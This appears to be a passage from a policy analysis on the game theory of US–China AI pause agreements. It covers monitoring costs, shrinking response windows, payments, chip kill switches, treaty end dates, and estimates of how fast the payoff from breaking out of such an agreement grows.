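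### Limiting one's own future strength

A rising state can also reassure its rival by becoming less strong than it could. Fearon (1995) mentions this, giving the example of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century powers that gained territory and were expected to let others make compensating gains. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models the idea formally. Two states bargain for two periods over a territory and over the resources, such as weapons, that determine who would win a war. The rising state can hand over some of those resources in the first period so that it can't exploit the strength they would have given it in the second. Chadefaux proves that the states never fight in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

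In the worked example, the rising side could agree to stop at a 0.5 chance of winning instead of rising to 0.6. It could then promise up to 6.4, more than the 6 its rival would get by fighting. If it will set all the terms next year, it has to stop at about 0.34, barely above the 0.3 it has now. It still gains by accepting this limit, because a war today would leave it with only 2.

Governments have made such bargains. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul held his navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up its plan to outbuild the British fleet and scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential for war, under a common authority. Chadefaux suspects that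 many more cases go unrecorded, because states that foresee trouble don't build the weapons.

An AI restraint agreement is already a bargain over power. Training limits and chip monitoring stop the restrained state's breakout capacity from rising, which reassures the leading state that provides the benefits. To reassure the restrained state, the leading state would have to limit its own lead or share enough technology to keep the other from falling too far behind. A joint pause reassures both states, but an agreement that lets the leading state keep advancing reassures only that state, so Chadefaux's result offers the restrained state little reassurance in that case.

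The model also assumes that both sides can see everything that matters. According to the LessWrong essay, satellites can help a government estimate the size of a rival's data centres but not which algorithms run inside them. A state also can't hand back what its researchers know. Chadefaux considers this less serious than it sounds, because intangible strengths such as knowledge and morale mostly work by making material ones more effective. For AI, that would mean bargaining over chips, as long as efficiency gains don't let a small hidden stock do the work of a large one.

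AI makes a country richer as well as stronger. Chadefaux argues that when the same thing provides both benefits and power, limiting power means giving up benefits, and war can return if the two states value the future differently. The most dangerous pairing is a patient, declining state and an impatient, rising one, because the rising state won't make large sacrifices now for a better future. He doubts, for example, that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Military AI might be easier to limit than commercial AI, but the two often use the same models and chips.

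A concession to one rival can also weaken a state against another. In a three-state version of the model, the middle state may prefer to fight a declining neighbour because the concessions needed to satisfy that neighbour would weaken the middle state too much in bargaining with the third. An American government that capped its AI systems to reassure China would have to consider how every other developer might take advantage of the cap.

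Leaders can also face personal danger for making such concessions. In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, was the target of an assassination attempt after signing the London Naval Agreement, which many right-wing politicians and the army saw as treason. Even a leader who accepts that risk can't guarantee that the next government will keep to the limits, so the rival also has to judge how long the limits would last after an election or a coup.

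## The case for shrinking the payoff from breakout

Compliance depends on the payoff from breakout as well as on the benefits of staying in. In the running example, halving the breakout payoff from 50 to 25 would extend the agreement from 3.8 years to 7.6. Doubling the benefit would extend it by the same amount, but would require another 10 a year in benefits. Slowing the payoff's annual growth from 20% to 10% instead would extend the agreement to 7.3 years.

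The value of a breakout depends on the odds of success as well as the prize. If failure carries no penalty, a one-in-five chance of winning something worth 250 is worth 50. An agreement can reduce the prize by making sure that rivals would soon have the same technology, and it can reduce the odds by exposing a secret project early enough for others to respond. The *response window* is the time in which a compliant state can still respond effectively to a rival's secret breakout. If the rival needs a year to catch up, an alarm in the third month leaves nine months to act, while an alarm in the fourteenth month comes too late.

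### How much monitoring a pause needs

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long a pause can last in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November 2026. A leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI systems and continue their safety research. At a review date, each government decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. Their payoffs depend on both choices:

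| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and that the two countries split control evenly unless one breaks out. The assumed chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

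Each country gets a higher payoff by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or advances (1.0 versus 0.6). Without monitoring, both advance and get 1.0, though each would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

With monitoring, a country that advances in secret faces some chance of exposure each month. If it is exposed within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because racing is worth more than the 0.6 the other country would get by not responding. The cheating country gains 0.7 if it escapes timely exposure and loses 1.5 if it doesn't, so it complies as long as the chance of timely exposure is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

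How much monitoring this takes depends on the window. If findings arrive at a rate of m a month and the window is w months, the chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw). It reaches 32% when

mw = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

For a 12-month window, m has to be 0.032, which means an average wait of 31 months before a finding. For a six-month window, m has to be twice as large.

Monitoring also costs each country 27m in the example. Neither country will pay more than it gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest window that satisfies both limits is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the pause is worth.

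This monitoring makes cheating unattractive but wouldn't reliably stop it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to at the start of the pause, a secret advance would succeed about half the time. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. The agreement therefore relies on each government making roughly the calculation above.

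### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's model, the follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. At first, learning supplies 81% of its progress and closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Learning slows as the follower has less left to copy, so a six-month lag takes 12 months to close once the leader has stopped.

The number of chips keeps growing during the pause. The model has computing power doubling every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year because quadrupling the computation only doubles the pace. A compliant follower doesn't use the extra chips for frontier research, but one that breaks out later starts with more of them and catches up sooner:

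| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. An agreement can hold only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

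An inspector would see nothing unusual at that date, because both countries' best systems are exactly as good as on the day they signed. In the shifts of power behind Powell's condition, by contrast, one side visibly gains on the other. Inspections also need to detect cheating faster as time passes. Detecting it within ten months would be enough at the start, but a breakout that starts in month 12 succeeds in under nine months.

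The result assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a government could use it for a large cyberattack. The model treats the pause as lost once the follower passes the leader's halted systems. But in Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would still lose the longer race, because its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. Even after waiting out a full 36-month pause, the leader would still be the first to build AI better than any human expert, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, a follower like this one has little reason to cheat.

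### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the date under other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
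| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| Both countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Agreements are hardest to start between closely matched rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up from six months behind in 4.4 months, because its own research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement with this follower could start only if monitoring were much cheaper. Halving the cost would cut the critical window from 6.89 months to 3.45, which is less than the 4.4 months the follower needs. The United States and China may be closer to this case than to the main example. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would need about six months to catch a paused American frontier, which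 is already less than the 6.89-month window.

If the two countries start out equal, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so how long the agreement holds depends on how large a lead has to be before it matters. It never holds if six months is enough, but it holds until month 22.8 if the cheater has to complete the full 18-month advance to AI that surpasses the best human experts.

In the model, the two countries split control under the agreement in the same proportions they would expect from a race. If the leader expects to win most of the control, the follower has less to gain from cooperating. The follower is then more tempted to break out, and it is also less willing than the leader to pay for monitoring.

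Matched safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6% over a compliant 36-month pause, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% risk raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The gain disappears if verifying the safety research raises monitoring costs by more than 27%.

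The game's risks are also much milder than the simulation's. In the simulation, a race that begins at once ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With that risk in the game, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days. The agreement seems to work best when governments fear a race enough to accept a pause but would still restart the race if they discovered cheating.

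These dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and he takes several other inputs, including the follower's lag and catch-up time, from the judgments of the AI Futures Project. The game covers a single round of decisions, without renewals or renegotiation, and assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. Renewals might make cooperation easier, while false alarms would make it harder. The monitoring cost also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into sensitive sites, which some scholars consider the main reason arms control is rare. Gan, the sole author, used AI software to derive and check the algebra and says he checked its output.

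The direction of change is more certain than the dates. Gan proves that if both frontiers stay fixed while the follower's research capacity grows, the time the follower needs to catch up keeps falling towards zero. If payoffs and monitoring costs also stay fixed, the agreement must eventually fail.

### Adding a payment to the game

Gan's game contains no benefits. The calculations that follow add one and are not Gan's results. Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.2, or 13% of what each gains from cooperating, after a review confirms that both complied. Compliance is now worth 2.7 to the follower and 2.3 to the leader, and the other payoffs stay the same. The follower's temptation falls to

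ln(2.2/1.7) = 0.258.

The leader now gains only 1.3 from the agreement, so the most it will pay for monitoring falls to 1.3/27 = 0.0481. The critical window is 0.258/0.0481, or about 5.4 months, and the agreement lasts until about month 26.

If the leader pays the 0.2 at signing and can't recover it, the follower keeps the money whether it complies, breaks out or gets caught. All its payoffs rise by the same amount, so its temptation stays at 0.383. But the leader is 0.2 poorer and less willing to pay for monitoring. The critical window rises to 0.383/0.0481, or about 8.0 months, and the agreement ends roughly four months earlier than it would with no payment.

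| Payment | Temptation | Most each will pay for monitoring (findings a month) | Critical window | Agreement lasts until about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.0556 | 6.9 months | Month 19 |
| 0.2 after a clean review | 0.258 | 0.0481 | 5.4 months | Month 26 |
| 0.2 at signing | 0.383 | 0.0481 | 8.0 months | Month 15 |
| 0.2 after a review that misses a successful breakout | 0.345 | 0.0481 | 7.2 months | Month 18 |
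| None, but a breakout is worth 0.2 less | 0.288 | 0.0556 | 5.2 months | Month 27 |

(The dates interpolate between Gan's catch-up times.)

A review can come back clean because the follower complied or because nobody found its secret project. If a successful cheater also collects the payment, as in the fourth row, its breakout is worth 3.4, and the agreement ends slightly sooner than with no payment. The leader therefore has to hold the money until a successful breakout would have become obvious, which is another reason to defer payments.

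The payment also increases the leader's temptation to break out. The leader still gets 3.2 from breaking out but only 2.3 from complying, so its temptation rises to ln(2.2/1.3) = 0.526, and deterring it takes a window of 10.9 months. The agreement survives in Gan's main example, where the follower has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. A payment above about 0.24 would require a window longer than 12 months, so the agreement could never start.

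In a variant of the model where the follower's time to answer the leader also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement lasts until month 12.4 without a payment. With the payment of 0.2, it lasts until about month 2, because the leader becomes the country more likely to leave.

Taking 0.2 off the value of a breakout avoids both problems. Both countries are less tempted to break out, both will pay as much for monitoring as before, and the critical window falls to 5.2 months for each. A payer who can either spend a given amount on benefits or reduce the payoff from breakout by the same amount should usually choose the reduction. Reducing the payoff isn't free, though, and the example doesn't include its cost.

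The form of the payment also matters because chips would speed up the follower's research. In a simplified version of Gan's model, a follower whose research speeds up by 10% catches up about 0.6 months sooner. If the chips raised its research speed by about 30%, the shorter catch-up time would roughly cancel the gain from the payment.

### Plan A: shared research and reversible chips

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend a deal along these lines in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which they present as a plan and not a prediction. In their scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. They pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040, delaying superintelligence by ten years.

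The deal starts with chips. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records and the power use of large data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario. The team expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed sites that the other side can audit. It estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

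The decade and the 12 months in Gan's example measure the time needed to reach different goals. Plan A's secret project has to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research itself. Gan's follower only has to pass systems that have stopped improving, and it copies methods from a leader six months ahead. This helps explain why it needs so much less time, even though its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. If passing a paused frontier is enough to do serious damage, the decade is much less reassuring.

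Plan A would also remove most research secrets. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, frontier training centres would publish their system designs, training methods and safety techniques, while centres that serve customers would remain private. This would reduce the payoff from breakout, because a country would find it hard to keep a clever idea to itself. It would also make cheating easier to spot.

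But secret projects can use the published methods too, and then they lack only chips. The AI Futures Project tries to limit this by improving algorithms more slowly and getting most of its progress from additional computing power.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that open research would probably produce an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict what researchers can share with each other. Kokotajlo's side replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would also damage public debate about AI risks. It said it would consider them if there were political will.

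Another commenter pointed out a problem with the critic's alternative, under which American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories. If they found an algorithm that needed only a few hidden chips, both governments would have it, and each could run it in secret. The critic replied that he mainly wanted to delay the discovery. Neither version of the plan seems able to work once such an algorithm is found.

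The plan's most unusual feature is that the parties can undo the growth in computing power. Each country could put its new data centres in a third country and give its rival a kill switch for them. In an example from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States builds nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips stop working unless they receive encrypted messages from China. The AI Futures Project calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*.

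This addresses the cause of Gan's shrinking window. If all the chips installed since signing stopped working when the deal collapsed, a country that broke out in year five would have only the chips it had in year one, plus any it had hidden. Growth in computing power would no longer raise the breakout payoff, though better algorithms still would.

Kill switches also help with what Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the "dry tinder" problem. While the deal lasts, huge numbers of chips serve customers instead of doing research on stronger AI. If the deal fails, governments could quickly move those chips to research, and the resulting intelligence explosion might be much faster than it would have been without a deal. If an ordinary race is 99% likely to end in extinction, this adds little risk. But if the ordinary risk is 10%, because a chip shortage would have slowed the race, the deal could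 make the outcome considerably worse.

A kill switch would require a government to trust its rival with a large part of its economy, since Plan A expects AI to take over most office work. A false alarm could cost both countries their data centres. If one government secretly found a way around the switch, it could disable its rival's chips and keep its own, restoring the advantage of striking first. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests exploring a version that limits computing power directly. This would be easier to enforce and leave less to destroy, but it would also leave fewer gains to share with the states that hold back.

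Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems generate. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own.

### Whether a one-in-ten chance is low enough

The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would succeed less than 10% of the time in its scenario, because it would have to both stay hidden and progress quickly. The organization concludes that the attempt wouldn't be worth making. A commenter on its blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so if China signed the agreement and ran a secret project, it would come out ahead even if the project failed.

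Whether he is right depends on the penalty for failure. In Gan's payoffs, a 10% chance of getting 3.2 instead of 2.5 is worth 0.07, and getting caught lowers the payoff by 1.5. A 5% chance of getting caught would cancel the gain, even if most failed projects went unnoticed. China would also give something up by signing, since its own companies would slow down.

But a decisive advantage would change the result. If success were worth 16 or more, about six times the value of cooperating, a government would take the one-in-ten chance even if every failure ended in exposure. A low chance of success therefore deters breakout only if the payoff is limited, which is the reason for spreading AI capabilities widely as well as searching for hidden chips.

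The estimate is tentative. The AI Futures Project says that members of its team had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario, and that it remains substantially uncertain.

### When training gets cheaper

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter than Plan A. It limits training and research towards superintelligence, and also bans research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think it would work if governments adopted it today, but warn that more capable AI or new development methods could weaken it.

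Their reason is that algorithmic progress has been cutting the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today, the draft's maximum, would take fewer than 10^22, the draft's monitoring threshold, in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without permission. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the limits every year until they were monitoring ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it's possible.

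Steady progress at least gives some warning. The *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven in one step, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. Another discovery like that could shorten the response window before inspectors had time to adjust.

A research ban is hard to verify, but Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments could interview them, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Critics worry that this would strengthen authoritarian governments by giving them more power over researchers and computing. The draft's reply is that the present course is worse, because if a private company built superintelligence, fewer than a dozen people could end up controlling it.

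The sharpest objection is that as long as the chips exist, a state that ignores the treaty might build dangerous AI before others could stop it. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would still keep the chips because people want to use current AI, and would rely instead on strong inspections and enforcement. If an agreement rewards states for holding back, dismantling the chips would also remove most of the benefits it could offer.

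Special chips could lengthen the window at a lower cost. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, discusses AI chips that contain a separate security processor. In a verification agreement, these chips would prove how their owners had used them, while in a ruleset agreement they would block uses that weren't permitted. A state leaving a verification agreement could use its chips freely at once, but one leaving a ruleset agreement would first have to defeat the chips' protection or find other chips, giving its rivals more time to respond.

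In Aarne and Petrie's stability model, both kinds of agreement could last under reasonable assumptions. They note the model's main simplifications, such as reducing the parties' actions and the possible outcomes to two each. They also question whether rivals would trust the chips, and suggest that each bloc could design a security processor, with the chip shutting down if the two processors disagree.

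Testing could detect tampering with large numbers of chips. If inspectors thoroughly examined one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one in a batch of 1,000 altered devices, and a 99% chance in a batch of 5,000. This works well against a project that needs thousands of altered chips to train a model, but much less well against theft, because one altered device might be enough to steal a powerful model. A state that stole a model would not have to train it, so the response window would shrink to the time the state needed to put it to use.

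### Choosing an end date

The parties can also choose how long the agreement lasts. Alexander argues that it shouldn't run for more than a decade or two, because arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, the hidden 1.5% of chips becomes more dangerous with time, and better hardware will one day let small groups train models that now need a huge data centre. The blogger hardlyworking1 likewise argues, in *Executive summary*, that a longer pause gives a defector more time to develop superintelligence in secret.

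A fixed end date also reduces the payoff from breakout late in the pause. Once the time left is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up, a secret advance can't overtake the leader before the leader restarts. In Gan's 36-month pause, this happens in month 31.8. But the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs in month 18.9, so for about 13 months the parties have no incentive to maintain it and the follower could still overtake the leader by breaking out.

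A pause of just under 26 months would have no such gap, because at month 18.9 the catch-up time and the time remaining would both be 6.9 months. With the payment of 0.2 after a clean review, the pause could last about 31 months. (Both figures assume the payoffs don't change with the length of the pause.) Plan A's 60-month pause is about twice as long, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or a way to stop the chips from accumulating.

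If everyone expects a race to start when the agreement ends in month 26, each government will want to prepare for it, and a secret project started in month 20 gives a head start even if it doesn't overtake anyone. The race could then start early, by the same reasoning that undermines cooperation before any known final date. In Plan A, the two countries continue to raise the limit together after a pause, so they still have something to lose at the end. In an agreement with payments, the payer could hold back the last payment until some time after the restart.

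Short renewable pauses keep the remaining time brief only if the leader is really prepared to restart when a term ends. If both countries expect to renew, a cheater expects the leader to stay paused well beyond the current term, and the end date no longer offers protection.

Scher and colleagues set no end date, because the agreement is meant to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. They concede that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with a race, but say it might not be enough. Governments might also have to end a longer pause early if a secret project seemed close to success, and would then have to choose between letting it finish and racing it.

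## How fast the payoff from going it alone is growing

Nobody has measured how fast the breakout payoff grows. Published figures on AI relate to the value of having the best systems, a state's chance of building them and the cost of trying. Most of these figures grow much faster than the 20% a year in the running example, but some are only loosely connected to the payoff.

### What AI systems can do

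METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier AI systems, tracks their *time horizon*, which is the length of task a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In January 2026, using a new set of tasks, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. Its previous set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days, or 4.6-fold growth a year. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for the newer GPT-5 by 55%.

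*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the new estimates, puts recent growth higher still, at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successful attempts). METR's own chart may be slow to show a change, because METR measures some models long after their release and skips others, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

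The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. It also finds that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

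A gain of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index can't be turned into a growth rate for the breakout payoff, because only the distance between models' scores is meaningful. Epoch set the scale by fixing one model at 130 and another at 150, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. At a score of 150, a gain of 14 points looks like 9% growth. If Epoch had fixed those two models at 30 and 50 instead, the same gain would look like 28%. On another scale that Epoch has used, the frontier rises by about 0.6 units a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of the index, which suits its equations and makes capability grow more than a millionfold a year.

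Time horizons are measured in real units, such as hours, but a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much. If each doubling of the horizon adds 10% to the breakout payoff, the payoff grows by 30% a year at METR's pace. If each doubling adds 50%, the payoff triples every year. No published study gives the right percentage, and it may not be constant. For example, a system's value to an attacker could jump from little to a great deal when it goes from carrying out most steps of a cyberattack to carrying out all of them.

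### What AI earns

Revenue is at least a measure in dollars. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third. Subtracting the second quarter from the first half leaves $4.73 billion for the first quarter, so revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

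*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. But growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.6 in a year. Anthropic's run rate, an unaudited figure that scales recent sales up to a full year, rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. That is 14% in a month, about the same pace as in the third quarter.

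Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue typically triples each year, but Anthropic is an outlier. A single company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, which doesn't increase the total value of frontier AI.

Revenue can overstate the breakout payoff because a state that broke out would have to find customers and pay for computing power. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing. But revenue also leaves out nearly all the military value, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than companies earn from them.

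Share prices reflect longer-term expectations. Early in November, The Standard reported that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion before the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. The price range in its prospectus implied about $1 trillion, and on its first day of trading, November 19, the market valued it at $2 trillion. Estimates of a leading AI company's value differed by a factor of two within weeks.

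A share price also grows more slowly than revenue, on average, because it already includes the growth that investors expect. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of any stream of income is this year's income plus 0.9 times next year's value. Next year's value can therefore exceed today's by at most 11%, unless the news is better than expected. The same limit applies to the breakout payoff if a state that breaks out today secures all the later income, so revenue could triple every year while the payoff rose by only 11% a year.

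### The cost of reaching a given level

When Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, they assumed that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from 1.5 to 10, partly because they cover different things. The range matters a great deal for the treaty's limits:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in computation | Time for a model at the draft treaty's cap (10^24 operations) to fall below its monitoring threshold (10^22) |
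|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 11.4 years |
| Initial training, frontier-sized models | 2.5 times | 5.0 years |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| The whole development process | 3.5 times | 3.7 years |
| The whole development process, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.0 years |

Falling costs can't raise the breakout payoff above the value of a successful breakout. Suppose that value is 100, and breaking out costs 50 today but the cost falls by two-thirds each year. The payoff rises from 50 to 83, then 94, then 98. Falling costs have a larger effect on states for which breaking out was too expensive. For a state that would have to spend 500 today, the payoff is −400 now, −67 next year and 44 the year after. A payer who had only one state to worry about at signing might have several two years later.

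The cost of reaching the frontier has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. If the leader keeps advancing, a state that wants to catch up faces this rising cost. In a joint pause, the frontier stays where it is and the cost of reaching it falls.

How far it falls depends on whether the improvements also work for small projects. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose estimates are the first two in the table, find that algorithms have improved faster for large models. In the most extreme version of this pattern that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available computing power, so a project with a fixed stock of chips eventually stops improving. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited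 to large models because those were the models they were building, whereas a secret project with few chips would look for algorithms that suit small models.

The stock of chips is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power is doubling every seven months, close to the six months that Gan assumed.

### How much time a larger benefit buys

Since doubling the benefit buys the time that the breakout payoff takes to double, each trend converts into a period:

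| If the breakout payoff grew as fast as | Yearly growth | Time bought by doubling the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The expected value of a lasting lead, at most | 11% | 6.6 years |
| The running example | 20% | 3.8 years |
| METR's horizons, if each doubling adds 10% to the payoff | 30% | 2.6 years |
| AI companies' typical revenue | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace | 4.6 times | 5.4 months |
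| METR's horizons themselves | 7 times | 4.3 months |
| Anthropic's revenue over the past year | 13 times | 3.2 months |

(The last figure comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which reports growth of about 1,200% in twelve months.)

The fastest growth rates can't last long. Anthropic earned revenue at a rate of about $68 billion a year in the third quarter. If that grew thirteenfold a year for two more years, it would reach $11.5 trillion, roughly a tenth of world output. Even if it only tripled each year, it would pass $16 trillion in five years. The commercial part of the payoff may therefore grow extremely fast for a few years, but then it has to slow. If so, the payer does best to plan for a high plateau that arrives soon, though the date is unknown.

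### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The payoff could grow faster than any of these trends if AI systems made AI research much more productive. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms, but further improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cunningham and colleagues work out when the first effect outweighs the second. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues even if the number of researchers and the computing power for training stay fixed. A secret project running on hidden chips would face roughly those limits.

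Their condition multiplies three numbers:

- **Algorithms from research effort.** Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so 1% more effort yields about 1% better algorithms.
- **Capability from algorithms.** Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to Epoch's index.
- **Research effort from capability.** This is the extra effective effort that comes from a model one point better, and hardly any direct evidence exists on it.

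The product has to exceed 1, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. To roughly estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies hadn't shown that AI sped engineers up. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% a point over the 16 points. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to report a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

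They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which they take from a 2024 study. Using the 2026 estimate of tenfold yearly progress instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. If research effort has also grown faster than they assume, the threshold rises again, reaching 12% if effort grows sixfold a year. A sharp rise in effort is plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

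Other evidence for a strong loop comes mostly from the developers. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The company also said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Financial Express. But writing most of the code doesn't mean doing most of the research, and faster programming does little to speed up a project that is waiting for experiments to finish.

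Cunningham and colleagues also describe *growth spurts*, which end once AI has improved the parts of the work it can. Suppose training has two steps that need equal computation, and AI cuts the computation for one of them to almost nothing. Efficiency nearly doubles, then stalls until someone improves the other step. For a payer, a spurt would resemble the temporary booms in the cartel models, except that the payoff from going it alone would stay at its new level afterwards.

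Progress could also speed up only in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software. This might have little effect on the wider economy, but it would matter to a government interested in cyberattacks, since that work is also software. The military part of the breakout payoff could then grow rapidly while AI companies' revenue grew at its usual pace, and a benefit tied to revenue would fall behind.

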